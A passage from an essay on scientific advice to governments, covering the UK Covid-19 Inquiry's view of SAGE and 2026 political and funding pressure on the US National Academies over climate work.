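Unlike most studies of advice, the inquiry could compare four governments facing the same virus. But all four relied heavily on SAGE, so comparing them shows more about politicians than about the design of SAGE. The inquiry learned about the advice itself largely from documents and from the people who gave or received it. One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that nobody had offered a convincing alternative to SAGE, and Hallett didn't propose one. She recommended recruiting experts openly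 and letting Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland nominate people to attend from the start. The UK government has responded to all 19 of her formal recommendations and promised to track its progress on those it has accepted.

### An independent body that needs government contracts

SAGE is part of the government, while the US National Academies are a private organization that federal agencies and Congress hire for advice. Under a special section of the advisory committee law, the Academies' committees have to be balanced and avoid conflicts of interest, but they can deliberate in private, so members can change their minds without the press reporting it.

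In 2026 these arrangements came under attack over climate science. The Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, jointly publish a scientific manual for judges, whose latest edition had a chapter on climate. The science reporter Clare Zhang (2026) writes in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* that 27 Republican attorneys general criticized the chapter in January. The Center removed it from its online manual, but the Academies kept it on their own website. Justice Elena Kagan later told senators that the Center acted because so many people thought the chapter was "slanted in a particular direction". That reason would apply even if the chapter was accurate, though a manual for judges needs to look impartial more than most books do.

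In April, Republicans on the House Science Committee (2026) questioned an Academies panel that is studying whether climate change makes particular storms and heatwaves worse. They cited an article in which Pielke accused the Academies of stealth advocacy. Their letter objected that panel members had been extensively involved in climate lawsuits, for example by writing briefs. It is reasonable to ask about this, since courts may use the panel's findings in such cases. The Academies had already removed one member, a scientist who led a campaign group's work on climate litigation. They did so in January 2025, on the same day that an oil industry blog criticized her.

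Critics of the panel wanted researchers' emails and other documents as well as its list of members. E&E News' *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* describes an effort to collect hundreds of them from researchers involved. Such emails can expose real bias, as those of the Climate Working Group did, but collecting them can also make scientists afraid to serve. Another member resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the administration would go after the panel.

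The panel published its report in July. Days later, Trump told officials to consider suspending or debarring the Academies, which would cut them off from federal money. In August the House Oversight Committee's *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin* (2026) presented the report as further evidence of bias, partly because the panel had written that this kind of research was "potentially relevant to several legal issues". That statement is true, and a panel can make it without taking a side in any lawsuit. Even if the panel was biased, debarment would also punish committees that study bridges and vaccines.

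The Academies depend heavily on money from the government they advise, but estimates of the share vary, so it is hard to say how badly debarment would hurt them. Federal money made up nearly half of their revenue in 2024, according to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service. Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026), a blog post that strongly opposes the campaign, puts the share at about 70 percent. The House Republicans' April letter says around 85 percent comes from government sources.

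The government can't debar the National Academies without a formal procedure. The lawyer David Robbins said in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026) in September that this procedure gets complicated when the president appears to have already announced the conclusion. But officials can stop signing contracts with the Academies without any such procedure. AIP's FYI reports that the Academies' operating arm lost more than 40 federal contracts and about 200 staff in 2025, before Trump had mentioned debarment.

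Congress still wants the National Academies' advice. In January 2026 it required NASA to hire them to study recent cuts to buildings, budgets and staff at the Goddard Space Flight Center. The Academies scheduled the public briefing on the study, *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard*, for December 4, while their own federal funding was still in question.
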